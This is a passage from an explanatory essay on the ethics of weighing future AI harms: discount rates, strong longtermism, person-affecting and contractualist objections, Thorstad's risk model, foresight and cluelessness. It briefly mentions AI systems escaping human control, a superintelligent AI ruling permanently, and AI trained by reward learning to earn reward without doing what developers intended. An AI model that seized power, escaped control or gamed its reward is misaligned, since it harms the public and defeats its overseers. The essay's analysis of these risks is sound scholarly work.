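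The table compares the schedule from February 2026 with the one they recommended. Each rate applies only to the years in its row, so an effect 40 years away is discounted at the first rate for 30 years and at the second for the remaining ten.

| Years ahead | February 2026 guidance | Recommended, standard projects | Recommended, "social insurance" projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
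| 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

Damage of £1 million in 100 years counts as about £51,000 today under the February guidance, £78,000 under the recommended standard schedule, and £339,000 under the one for social insurance.

The February guidance also told officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference for any proposal assessed over more than 50 years. This followed the 2006 Stern Review of climate change, which argued that applying pure time preference is indefensible when a policy irreversibly transfers large amounts of wealth from future people to present ones. Freeman and Groom would instead have officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period. That would show more clearly which generation bears a harm, but officials would no longer see directly whether pure time preference had changed their ranking of the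 options.

US regulators follow a White House document called Circular A-4. Its 2003 edition asks agencies to report results using discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects how people trade present consumption against later consumption, and the higher one reflects the pre-tax return on private investment that a regulation might displace. The Biden administration replaced both with a main rate of 2% in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 edition.

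An American agency that follows this guidance will produce two values for a harm a century away, one 45 times the other. The 2003 edition allows an extra calculation at a lower discount rate for rules with important effects on later generations.

### Discounting the future because of catastrophe

The British discount rate has long included an allowance for catastrophe, which is odd when the policy being assessed is meant to prevent one. The February guidance set this allowance, L, at 1% a year to cover events such as natural disasters that could disrupt a project's benefits, plus a small premium for economic risk. Freeman and Groom note that it was supposed to include existential risk, individual deaths and obsolescence, all "in unspecified quantities".

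The reasoning is sensible for a railway. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year of destroying the line or its passengers, the expected benefits in year 50 are only 60.5% of those planned. Officials can treat the 1% chance as fixed because the railway does not affect it.

A programme to prevent catastrophes is meant to lower L, the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If it cuts L from 1% to 0.9%, the probability of reaching year 50 without a catastrophe rises from 60.5% to 63.6%, and the expected value of every benefit planned for that year rises by about 5%. An official who keeps L fixed at 1% will miss this gain unless they add it to the programme's benefits separately.

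A fixed allowance can also make prevention look less worthwhile as the danger grows. If officials decide that the world has become more dangerous and raise L to 2%, the present value of protecting people in 50 years falls by about 40%. Part of that fall is justified, because preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow. So officials should keep discounting for dangers that the programme can't affect, and count any reduction in the dangers it can affect as a benefit.

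Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but reinterpret it as a risk premium, which lowers the value of projects that pay off mostly when society is already doing well. Pandemic preparedness, by contrast, may look wasteful for decades and then be extremely valuable when people are sick and the economy is shrinking. For "social insurance" projects like this, they recommend replacing the 1% with −0.5%, which reduces the short-term rate to 1.5%. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualifies.

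The examples given are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, but a programme to contain AI-assisted biological attacks would seem to meet the same test. The lower discount rate would raise the weight of benefits ten years away by about 16% and roughly double the weight of those 50 years away.

The insurance argument fits extinction less well. It works because survivors of a disaster are poorer and so need help more, but extinction leaves no survivors. For very large or very long projects of any kind, Freeman and Groom think officials should analyse the effects on welfare directly instead of relying on a standard discount rate.

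## Do future people have as strong a claim as people harmed now?

If a death counts the same whenever it happens, the number of people still to come matters a great deal. About 8 billion people are alive today. If humanity lasts another million years, roughly the span of a typical mammal species, and 10 billion people live in each century, 100 trillion people will live after us. Someone who values each of them as much as a person alive now could conclude that a small change in the odds of that future matters more than almost any harm today.

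Many critics of this conclusion accept that dates don't matter in themselves. They disagree about what we owe to people who may never exist, and about whether many tiny chances can outweigh one person's serious claim.

### The argument for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects more than about a century away are the most important feature of our biggest decisions. Greaves and MacAskill defend it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) as applied to choosing a career and to spending money that could go to any cause. Many longtermists are more moderate. The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, wrote in a 2024 comment on *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* that he does not endorse the strong version.

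Greaves and MacAskill's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's welfare matters equally whenever they live.
2. In expectation, far more people will live in the far future than are alive now.
3. Some actions available today would improve the prospects of the far future, and the improvement would last.
4. So the best of these actions do many times more expected good than the best ways of helping people in the next hundred years.
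5. When far more good is at stake, and achieving it requires neither serious wrongdoing nor a very large sacrifice, we ought to choose an option close to the best.
6. So in these decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future.

The first premise rules out pure time preference, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of it would defeat the argument. They defend the third by pointing to conditions that would last a very long time once they began, such as extinction or rule by a superintelligent AI, which could copy itself and so never die. The fifth premise is for people who reject utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever produces the most welfare.

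The calculation for AI is short. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the next century, well below the 1% to 10% that experts tend to give. They assume that $1 billion, spent carefully, would prevent 1% of those catastrophes:

0.1% × 1% × 100 trillion lives = 1 billion lives

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that AI safety spending saves 100 lives per $100 if people never settle other planets or build conscious machines. Bednets against malaria, their benchmark for helping people now, save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. On these figures AI safety does 4,000 times as much good. Their main estimate allows for space settlement and conscious machines, and puts the number of future lives at a trillion trillion. This raises the benefit of AI safety to a trillion lives per $100.

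They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the 1%. A lot depends on this guess, because if only 100 trillion people are to come, bednets save more lives per $100 than either of their two better-documented examples, pandemic preparedness (0.02 lives) and further asteroid detection (0.00003). A reader who distrusts both the guess about AI and forecasts of space settlement has little reason to accept the conclusion.

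The calculation also assumes that AI safety is short of money. In 2020, the only major foundation focused on the field was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Britain's AI Security Institute alone now has a budget more than twice that, so the next $1 billion may achieve less.

The first premise should still appeal to people who fight discrimination. Baum finds it ironic that one principle of equality underlies both opposition to racial bias and the decision to ignore that bias in favour of long-term issues. Someone who thinks a Black patient's health matters as much as a White patient's denies that group membership changes the value of a life, and people born in 2300 look like another such group. But we can agree to weigh equal interests equally and still not know whether someone who will never exist has any interests, or whether a tiny chance for each of a billion people adds up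 to a large claim.

### Does anyone lose by never being born?

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second many times worse because it would also prevent all later lives. On a person-affecting view, failing to create someone wrongs nobody, so the second war is worse only by the deaths of the remaining 1%, about 80 million people.

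Many philosophers combine this with a view called the Asymmetry, which holds that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but have no duty to create good ones. On this view, a couple who stay childless do nothing wrong, however happy their child would have been, but they would do wrong if they conceived a child who they knew would live in constant agony. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) tries to fit the Asymmetry into a complete moral theory.

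If these views are right, the 100 trillion lives no longer count as a reason to prevent extinction. Greaves and MacAskill largely accept this, but point out that some AI catastrophes would leave a large population alive. A dictator could use superintelligent AI to take control of the world and then hand power to the AI, which might rule billions of people for as long as civilisation lasts. Large numbers of people would exist with or without the dictatorship, so the case for preventing it is that lives would go better, and this doesn't depend on the value of creating them. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry has a further reason to prevent the dictatorship if its subjects would be miserable.

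This answer covers only some AI catastrophes. If an AI system killed everyone and filled the galaxy with machines, people with person-affecting views would regard that as extinction unless the machines were conscious. If one AI catastrophe in ten would leave a large population living badly, and sparing someone such a life is as good as saving a life, the figure would fall from 100 lives per $100 to 10 lives per $100, which is still 400 times the figure for bednets.

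A second difficulty is that any policy large enough to change the distant future also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations entirely different people would be alive. The dictatorship's subjects would owe their existence to it, and if their lives were worth living, they could not complain that it had made them worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments could excuse climate change in the same way, since most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, whose identities depend on climate policy. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse. A looser person-affecting view avoids the problem by comparing how well people live in each future, whoever they are, and people who hold it will generally agree with longtermists about the dictatorship.

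### Can many small chances outweigh one serious claim?

Other critics object to adding up claims at all. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, asks us to choose between saving one person from a grave harm and saving many people from a lesser one. Some philosophers think we should save the larger group if it is large enough, some think we should always save the one person, and others think it depends on how close the harms are in severity. On this last view, ten people facing severe disability might outweigh one facing death, but no number of people with headaches could.

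People who compare claims one at a time also have to decide how to treat risk. One approach is to measure a person's claim by how much they can expect to gain. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* attributes this approach to contractualists, who think we should act in ways we could justify to each person affected. Heikkinen imagines a donor, Sarah, who could give $1 million to about a thousand very poor households or to an institute doing fundamental research on AI. The households would certainly benefit a great deal, while each future person would get only a tiny chance of benefiting. Heikkinen thinks that on the most plausible views of this kind, Sarah should help the households even if the research has the higher expected value, but doesn't argue that such views are right.

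The same reasoning favours people who suffer discrimination. If a charity's lawyers can cancel a €20,000 debt that the Dutch tax authority wrongly imposed on a family, the family will certainly gain, whereas the $1 billion AI programme would give each future person a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping a catastrophe. On this view the family comes first, even if the future held a thousand times as many people. Curran likewise argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

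Victims of discrimination can also complain that somebody has wronged them, not only that they missed out on help. A state that runs a discriminatory system has a duty to stop and to compensate its victims, and doing good elsewhere doesn't remove that duty. Longtermists can accept much of this, because their fifth premise makes an exception for serious wrongdoing. The question is harder for a charity or research council that had no part in the discrimination and has to choose whom to help.

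Greaves and MacAskill respond with cases in which small chances do seem to add up to a duty. One more British soldier in the Second World War made almost no difference to any other person's prospects, and neither does one voter or one person who cuts their carbon emissions. At least some of these people ought to act anyway. But Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that none of these people gives up a chance to save many identified people. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* adds that we can care about future people as individuals and still care how many of them there are, and that good people want to do more than their duty.

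Neither side can apply its principle without limit. If certain benefits always came first, we would have to save one identified patient however many anonymous patients died as a result. To avoid this, the philosopher Johann Frick also gives some weight to the total benefit. Heikkinen therefore stipulates that the AI research would do more good than the cash "but not by an overwhelmingly large amount". Greaves and MacAskill think the difference is overwhelming. If they are right, a critic who gives weight to total benefit may have to side with them.

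Comparing claims one at a time also gives less weight to some present harms. If hiring software slightly lowers the chances of a million applicants, each applicant's expected loss is small. Each may have a strong complaint about unfair treatment, but a much weaker claim to help than a family facing eviction.

### The worst off and the people closest to us

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If economic growth continues, future people will be richer, so a prioritarian might put today's poor ahead of them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that catastrophes leave people the worst off, so extra concern for the badly off is a reason to prevent catastrophes. This reply works well for a lasting dictatorship but less well for extinction, where most of the harm, on the longtermist view, is the loss of good lives.

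Special duties could also justify favouring people alive now. Parents owe more to their children than to strangers, and a government arguably owes more to the people it governs now than to people in 2300. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls giving later generations less weight on these grounds "discounting for kinship". Unlike pure time preference, it depends on who is deciding, so people in 2300 could rightly favour their contemporaries.

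Greaves and MacAskill find some versions of this view plausible but doubt that any would discount the future enough to defeat their argument. On their figures for AI, bednets would be the better choice only if someone alive today counted more than 4,000 times as much as a future person. Few people think their duties to contemporaries are that much stronger. If a benefit's weight falls in proportion to the recipient's income, the same result would require future people to be 4,000 times as rich as the families who receive bednets. If the future's advantage were much smaller, a weaker priority for people alive today or a smaller income gap could overturn it.

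### How lasting danger shrinks the future

Longtermists often believe that the risk of existential catastrophe is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. He accepts expected value reasoning and the importance of future lives, and doesn't rely on any of the moral objections above.

Suppose that each century humanity survives has a value of v, and that each century carries the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

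v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries, however long humanity could survive in principle.

Now suppose that a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the probability of surviving this century by f × r. Survival secures this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

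f × r × v/r = f × v

The programme's expected benefit is the same whatever the level of risk, because when the risk is higher, the programme removes more of it but protects a shorter expected future. For example, removing a tenth of a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points and protects an expected five centuries, while removing a tenth of a 2% risk raises the chance by 0.2 points and protects an expected fifty centuries. The expected gain in both cases is a tenth of a century.

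Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would gain only one century. Thorstad tries more generous assumptions, but they don't help much while the risk stays high. A programme that cut the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would gain five-ninths of a century. If instead the value of each century grew steadily, so that the tenth was worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain half of the present century's value.

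The result changes a lot if the danger soon passes. Many longtermists think we live in a "time of perils", in which we can destroy ourselves but have not yet learned to control our technology. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and then falls.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
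|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The gain is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

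So we need a reason to expect the risk to fall, and Thorstad finds the usual ones weak. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but gave few details. Countries may learn to act together and take account of everyone's safety, but the later risk might need to fall much further than this would achieve. India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so counting everyone's safety would make preventing extinction less than seven times as important to either of them as it is now.

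Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption does less for them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it.

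Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the dangerous period, for instance by putting the world under a single power that could manage the risks. This is a large gap when the model is applied to AI, because Greaves and MacAskill expect that whoever controls a superintelligence could keep power for as long as civilisation lasts.

Longtermists also don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it never drops. The expected gain is 1% × 160v + 99% × 0.1v, or about 1.7v, 17 times the gain if the risk were certain to stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point against Thorstad, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. This is a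 good reply, but nearly all the expected gain then comes from an unlikely scenario, and people disagree about how far to trust small probabilities.

Thorstad's model also changes the comparison with bednets. With 10 billion lives a century, an expected future of 100 trillion lives implies a constant risk of about 0.01% a century. If the total risk stayed at 20% a century, surviving this century would protect only about 50 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 reduction would then be worth 0.05 lives per $100, which is twice the figure for bednets instead of 4,000 times. Giving modest extra weight to the worst off, or to people alive now, would reverse the ranking.

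But f × v can still be large by ordinary standards. If $1 billion removed 1% of this century's total risk, the gain would be 100 million lives, 400 times as many as the same money would save through bednets. The model gets rid of the astronomical numbers, but a funder still needs to know how much it costs to reduce the risk.

### Whom does longtermism serve?

Some critics are more worried about how people use longtermism than about whether it is true. In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does some harm now and could one day wipe out humanity. To avoid regulation, the billionaire funds thinkers who focus on the distant danger, so that the public believes somebody is dealing with the "big" threat. They say that institutes studying existential risk from AI get much of their money from billionaires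 who are developing AI, while research on harmful current products struggles for funding. They accept that the philosophers mean well.

The charge that longtermism neglects the global South has a basis in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison. They would move money from bednets in malarial regions to AI safety, and they think a graduate who could become a development economist would do more good as an AI safety researcher. The people who would lose out are among the poorest in the world, while most of the AI organisations Greaves and MacAskill list are American or British. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, criticise AI governance more broadly. They argue that what people regard as the "worst case" depends on their culture, and that rules written by rich countries and companies leave out the experience of people in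 the global South.

Longtermists can reply that an argument may be sound even if rich people profit from it. Greaves and MacAskill also list a ruler using AI to hold power permanently among the catastrophes to prevent, so elites who might exploit their view also have reason to fear it. And if people matter equally whenever they live, they should also matter equally wherever they live.

There is some evidence that thinking about the future makes people less partial to their own country. In a study reported in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked Americans to choose between a charity for their compatriots and one for whoever needed the money most. The further in the future the beneficiaries lived, the more participants favoured the global charity, even when the researchers told them to assume that the United States would exist in 500 years. But participants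 were thinking about foreigners in the distant future, so the result is weak evidence about whether longtermists will pay for bednets this year.

These replies are a better answer to the claim that longtermism is false than to the claim that companies misuse it. A regulator could accept all six steps of Greaves and MacAskill's argument and still be suspicious of a company that brings up superintelligence whenever it is asked about its hiring software.

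### Dangers to people already alive

Many of the possible victims of an AI catastrophe are alive now, though people often treat concern about such a catastrophe as concern for future generations. If someone used AI to start a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity in 2035, most of the dead would be people who exist today. Person-affecting views give full weight to their deaths. A cost-benefit analysis could examine whether saving those lives alone would justify the cost of prevention, without assuming longtermism.

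Contractualists may still put the family with the wrongful debt first. The $1 billion programme would reduce each living person's risk by only 1 in 100,000, so each living person also has a weak claim to it. Contractualists object to adding up small chances, regardless of when the people concerned live.

People who care most about the living can favor different projects from people who care most about the unborn. Suppose a sealed shelter would let 10,000 people survive a disaster that killed everyone else. Someone who cares only about people alive today would value it for those 10,000 lives. A longtermist might value it far more, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a million years. Faster detection of ordinary epidemics might save many more than 10,000 people alive today but do little to prevent extinction.

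The shelter is worth so much to a longtermist only if its survivors rebuild. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, whose work Tremlett also includes, compare extinction with a disaster that kills 10% of humanity. If the population recovers, most future lives go ahead as before, and extinction is a much greater loss. But if the population stays 10% smaller forever, the disaster also removes 10% of all future lives. In that case, preventing the disaster does as much for the future, per present life saved, as preventing extinction.

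Alexandrie and Eden examined three models of population growth. None of them predicted a recovery from a disaster that destroyed people, equipment and natural resources in equal proportion. If those models are right, longtermists have less reason to single out extinction and more reason to spend money on preventing smaller disasters, which people alive today are more likely to face.

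## How far ahead can anyone foresee well enough to act?

Nobody can predict how AI will have changed society in 30 years. But people can often spot a particular danger before it causes much harm, and that may be enough to act on. The reliability of this foresight depends less on the number of years than on how much the technology and the society around it change in that time.

### Easy to change or easy to understand

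In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time people know, changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary of the first half: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

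Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars in 1908, but nobody could have anticipated the harm from air pollution or lead in petrol. Those problems are obvious now, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

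Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would help. The Dutch benefits system did not meet this standard, since relaxing its strict rules did not give families back the homes they had lost.

Croy objects that this kind of flexibility costs money, and that we can't tell how much to buy without some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908 nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor air pollution, or whether it was worth paying for. But foresight comes in degrees, and it was much easier to forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908. Croy recommends that while developers know little, they pursue several designs and make sure some are easy to correct.

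*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks. It finds that the dilemma is real but that societies often get around it. The first three rows of the table show types of risk that societies have managed fairly well, and the last three show types they have found harder to manage.

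| Type of risk | Example | What made it easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of harm | Air pollution from a new machine | Scientists know what the pollutant does, even if the machine is new |
| Rare disasters at a few expert-run sites | Nuclear power | Operators can add layers of safety without predicting each accident |
| Danger from research itself | Early genetic engineering | Funders and scientists can pause the work |
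| New kind of harm | Damage to the ozone layer | Industry already relied on the chemicals when scientists found the harm |
| Harm that depends on how people react | Smartphones | Effects appear only as people change their habits |
| Loosely defined technology | AI, nanotechnology | One name covers many different risks, so rules easily miss their target |

AI as a whole belongs in the last row, but particular risks fit better elsewhere. Researchers understand well how biased records lead to biased predictions, so a regulator can expect the problem in a system that nobody has built yet. A system escaping human control would be a new kind of harm, which makes it much harder to prepare for. It may help that only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, which makes those companies a little like nuclear operators. But that advantage disappears if a company publishes a model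 for anyone to download.

The successes may also be partly due to luck. In the 1970s, biologists paused their first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and went ahead under stricter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, but the article concedes that the scientists may have judged the risk well or may simply have been lucky.

### When an "if" becomes a "then"

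People who look far ahead may start to treat a guess as a fact. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought this had happened in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticises arguments in which a writer supposes that some technology might become possible and then demands that we deal with its consequences now. The writer drops the "if", and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

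One of Nordmann's examples concerns brain implants that let paralysed patients spell out words on a computer. In 2002 patients could transmit 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that nobody had given a reason to expect this rate to continue. He also doubted that picking out letters by concentrating was a step towards transmitting thoughts.

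Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. Nobody asked ethicists to work out how people should live in a flooded world. Ethicists have limited time, and he wants them to spend it on what researchers are doing and promising now.

Nordmann is right that it is a mistake to treat a possible technology as a certain one. If a system has a 5% chance of ever being built and would then do £1 billion of damage, the expected loss is £50 million, and assuming it will be built overstates that loss twentyfold. But an expected loss of £50 million still justifies some preparation.

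Nordmann's treatment of AI shows the risk of dismissing a scenario. Nick Bostrom had written that we should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann replied that this was a poor reason to take it seriously, and that the scenario "remains incredible". Bostrom's reason was weak, but even Ege Erdil's relatively late median date for full automation, 2040, falls well within those 50 years. If Erdil is right, ethicists who followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 lost years of preparation.

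### The technological horizon

Some ethicists have tried to look ahead without repeating the mistake that Nordmann describes. They limit themselves to what lies within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures we can understand fairly well from what we know about current AI and current society. The method has three steps:

1. Hold today's laws, companies and political systems roughly fixed. If everything can change at once, there is nothing to reason from.
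2. Assume that AI gains an ability that would be a plausible extension of what it can do now.
3. Look for features of such a system that would make a particular harm or benefit more likely, without trying to predict how everything will turn out.

Suppose AI agents become able to do anything on a computer that a competent office worker can. A few large technology companies already control the platforms on which people shop, work and talk to each other. If those companies also run the agents, more of their users' decisions will pass through their systems, and the companies will probably gain power. This is a hazard rather than a forecast, since regulators might intervene or people might choose agents they control themselves.

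This method treats the hazard as hypothetical throughout, which addresses much of Nordmann's complaint. It also avoids assuming that a technology determines its own effects. But anyone dividing a budget still needs to know how likely the hazard is, which the method, by design, does not estimate.

Supporters of looking ahead think it is most worthwhile when four conditions hold: the technology is advancing quickly, discoveries can reach the public soon after researchers make them, the best and worst outcomes are far apart, and people can still influence which of them occurs. AI is clearly advancing quickly, and its best and worst outcomes are clearly far apart, but how soon its discoveries can reach the public is disputed. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people through a software update, but a hospital may take years to reorganise its work around the model. AI-written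 propaganda could therefore spread much faster than harm from automated medical decisions.

AI meets the fourth condition unusually well, because developers can shape a system's behaviour while they build it. Ethicists who debated human cloning could say whether it should go ahead, but had little influence over how it would work. Ethicists outside the AI companies can influence how AI systems behave only if the companies listen or a government makes them listen.

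### Is transformative AI beyond the horizon?

Some supporters of the method place transformative AI within such a horizon, even though by definition it would change nearly every part of society. They argue that it has a real chance of arriving within a decade, that today's leading companies would probably build it from designs like today's, and that the world would still look much as it does now. If so, we already know a good deal about the technology and its setting, and we know whom to regulate.

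The first assumption is that future AI will use similar technology. Supporters point out that DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, has broadly the same architecture as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But GPT-2 often became incoherent within a page, while R1 could solve difficult competition problems in mathematics, and someone who understood GPT-2 perfectly could hardly have predicted that. A shared design makes it easier to predict how systems will fail than what they will be able to do. As long as developers train AI by rewarding it, some systems will probably learn to earn the reward without doing what their developers wanted. Even that prediction becomes less certain if AI systems start to invent their own successors.

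The second assumption, that the world will still be similar, is plausible for the day transformative AI arrives but not for long afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a scenario in which decades of technical change take place within a few years. A government can reasonably plan for the start of that period by asking which companies would control the first transformative systems, what existing law would let those companies do, and who could order a data centre to shut down. It should put much less trust in a detailed plan for the economy ten years later.

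This means we can foresee more about transformative AI the sooner it comes. Today's systems and institutions are a fair guide if it arrives in three years, but by 2060 both may have changed so much that most preparation done now will be useless.

### What if most effects are unforeseeable?

Even a well-understood policy has effects far beyond any horizon. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this point to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out his reasoning. Many acts influence which people are later born, and those people's lives have effects that nobody can trace. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If only the total matters, we can hardly tell whether any act was right, even whether Hitler was wrong to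 start the Holocaust. Since we plainly can tell, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, agrees that we can't know which acts will turn out best. In *Cluelessness*, she imagines helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay means that a different sperm reaches the egg, so a different person is born and lives a whole life.

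These effects persist and don't neatly cancel out. If each one is equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, their total will on average be about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000.

Greaves thinks expected value can still guide us in such cases. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, and we have no reason to think either act more likely to do so. Possibilities that are equally probable whatever we do don't change which act has the higher expected value, so we can choose between the acts by the effects we can foresee.

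This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can produce contradictions. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red could be one in two if we count red and not red, or one in ten if we count ten colours. Greaves replies that some limited version must be right, since we rely on one when we interpret medical trials. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that practical reasoning is impossible without the principle.

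Indifference doesn't help when we have good reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. For example, bednets save children from malaria, which also affects population size. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad, and either effect could be larger than the benefit to the children. Because the two sets of arguments are so different, we can't assume they balance.

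Research on AI safety has the same problem. Better methods of control could prevent a catastrophe, but they could also persuade companies to release powerful systems sooner. Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate, 100 lives saved per $100, assumes that the money helps. If there is instead a 45% chance that it backfires and does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, the expected benefit falls to 10 lives per $100. If the chance of backfiring is 55%, the same $100 leads to an expected loss of 10 lives, so someone who can't tell 45% from 55% doesn't know whether to support the research.

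Greaves suggests describing this state of mind with a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and considers three rules for choosing:

- On the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. Funding the research and not funding it are then both permissible.
- On the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other is better at any probability in the range, so neither choice is permissible.
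- On the third rule, there is no fact about whether either choice is permissible, because the probabilities in the range disagree.

She tentatively prefers the third because it best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But she isn't sure the discomfort is justified. Decisions about going to war, changing jobs or having children have the same structure, and most people manage to make them.

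Other philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore worse than she believes. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), by contrast, argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even if we can't trace the results of a single act. This argument suits public policy well. Nobody can trace every effect of one air accident investigation, but countries that investigate accidents have good reason to expect safer flights.

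An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that consequences can matter even if we are bad at predicting them. That is a good defence of consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help a funder decide where to send money.

Cluelessness affects work on present harms too. A law that requires audits of hiring software might make hiring fairer, or it might lead employers to rely on personal recommendations that nobody audits. But we can measure the direct effects of such a law within a few years and amend the law if needed, whereas we may never learn whether research meant to prevent a catastrophe helped. Funders who worry about this can favour projects that have few plausible ways to backfire. For instance, stockpiling protective masks against an AI-designed virus is less likely to speed up dangerous AI than research that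 makes AI systems more useful.

### How unlikely must a disaster be before we can ignore it?

We can often judge an act without knowing how it will turn out. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, imagines a psychopath who could connect a doomsday device to the toss of a fair coin. If he did, billions of people might die, but it isn't true that they would. The act would still be monstrous, because a 50% chance of killing billions is far too high.

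In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. Emergency departments already apply this reasoning when they examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts treat the false alarm as the worse error, so they let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

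Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the cold could make its rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. An AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, so Price wants a much stricter standard and suggests that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

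Price admits that the comparison with aviation is crude. A flight is a single event, and it isn't clear whether a limit for AI should apply to each new model, each year or the whole century. But published estimates are well above the limit of 1 in 10 million. Even the lowest forecasting tournament estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 0.01%, is a thousand times higher.

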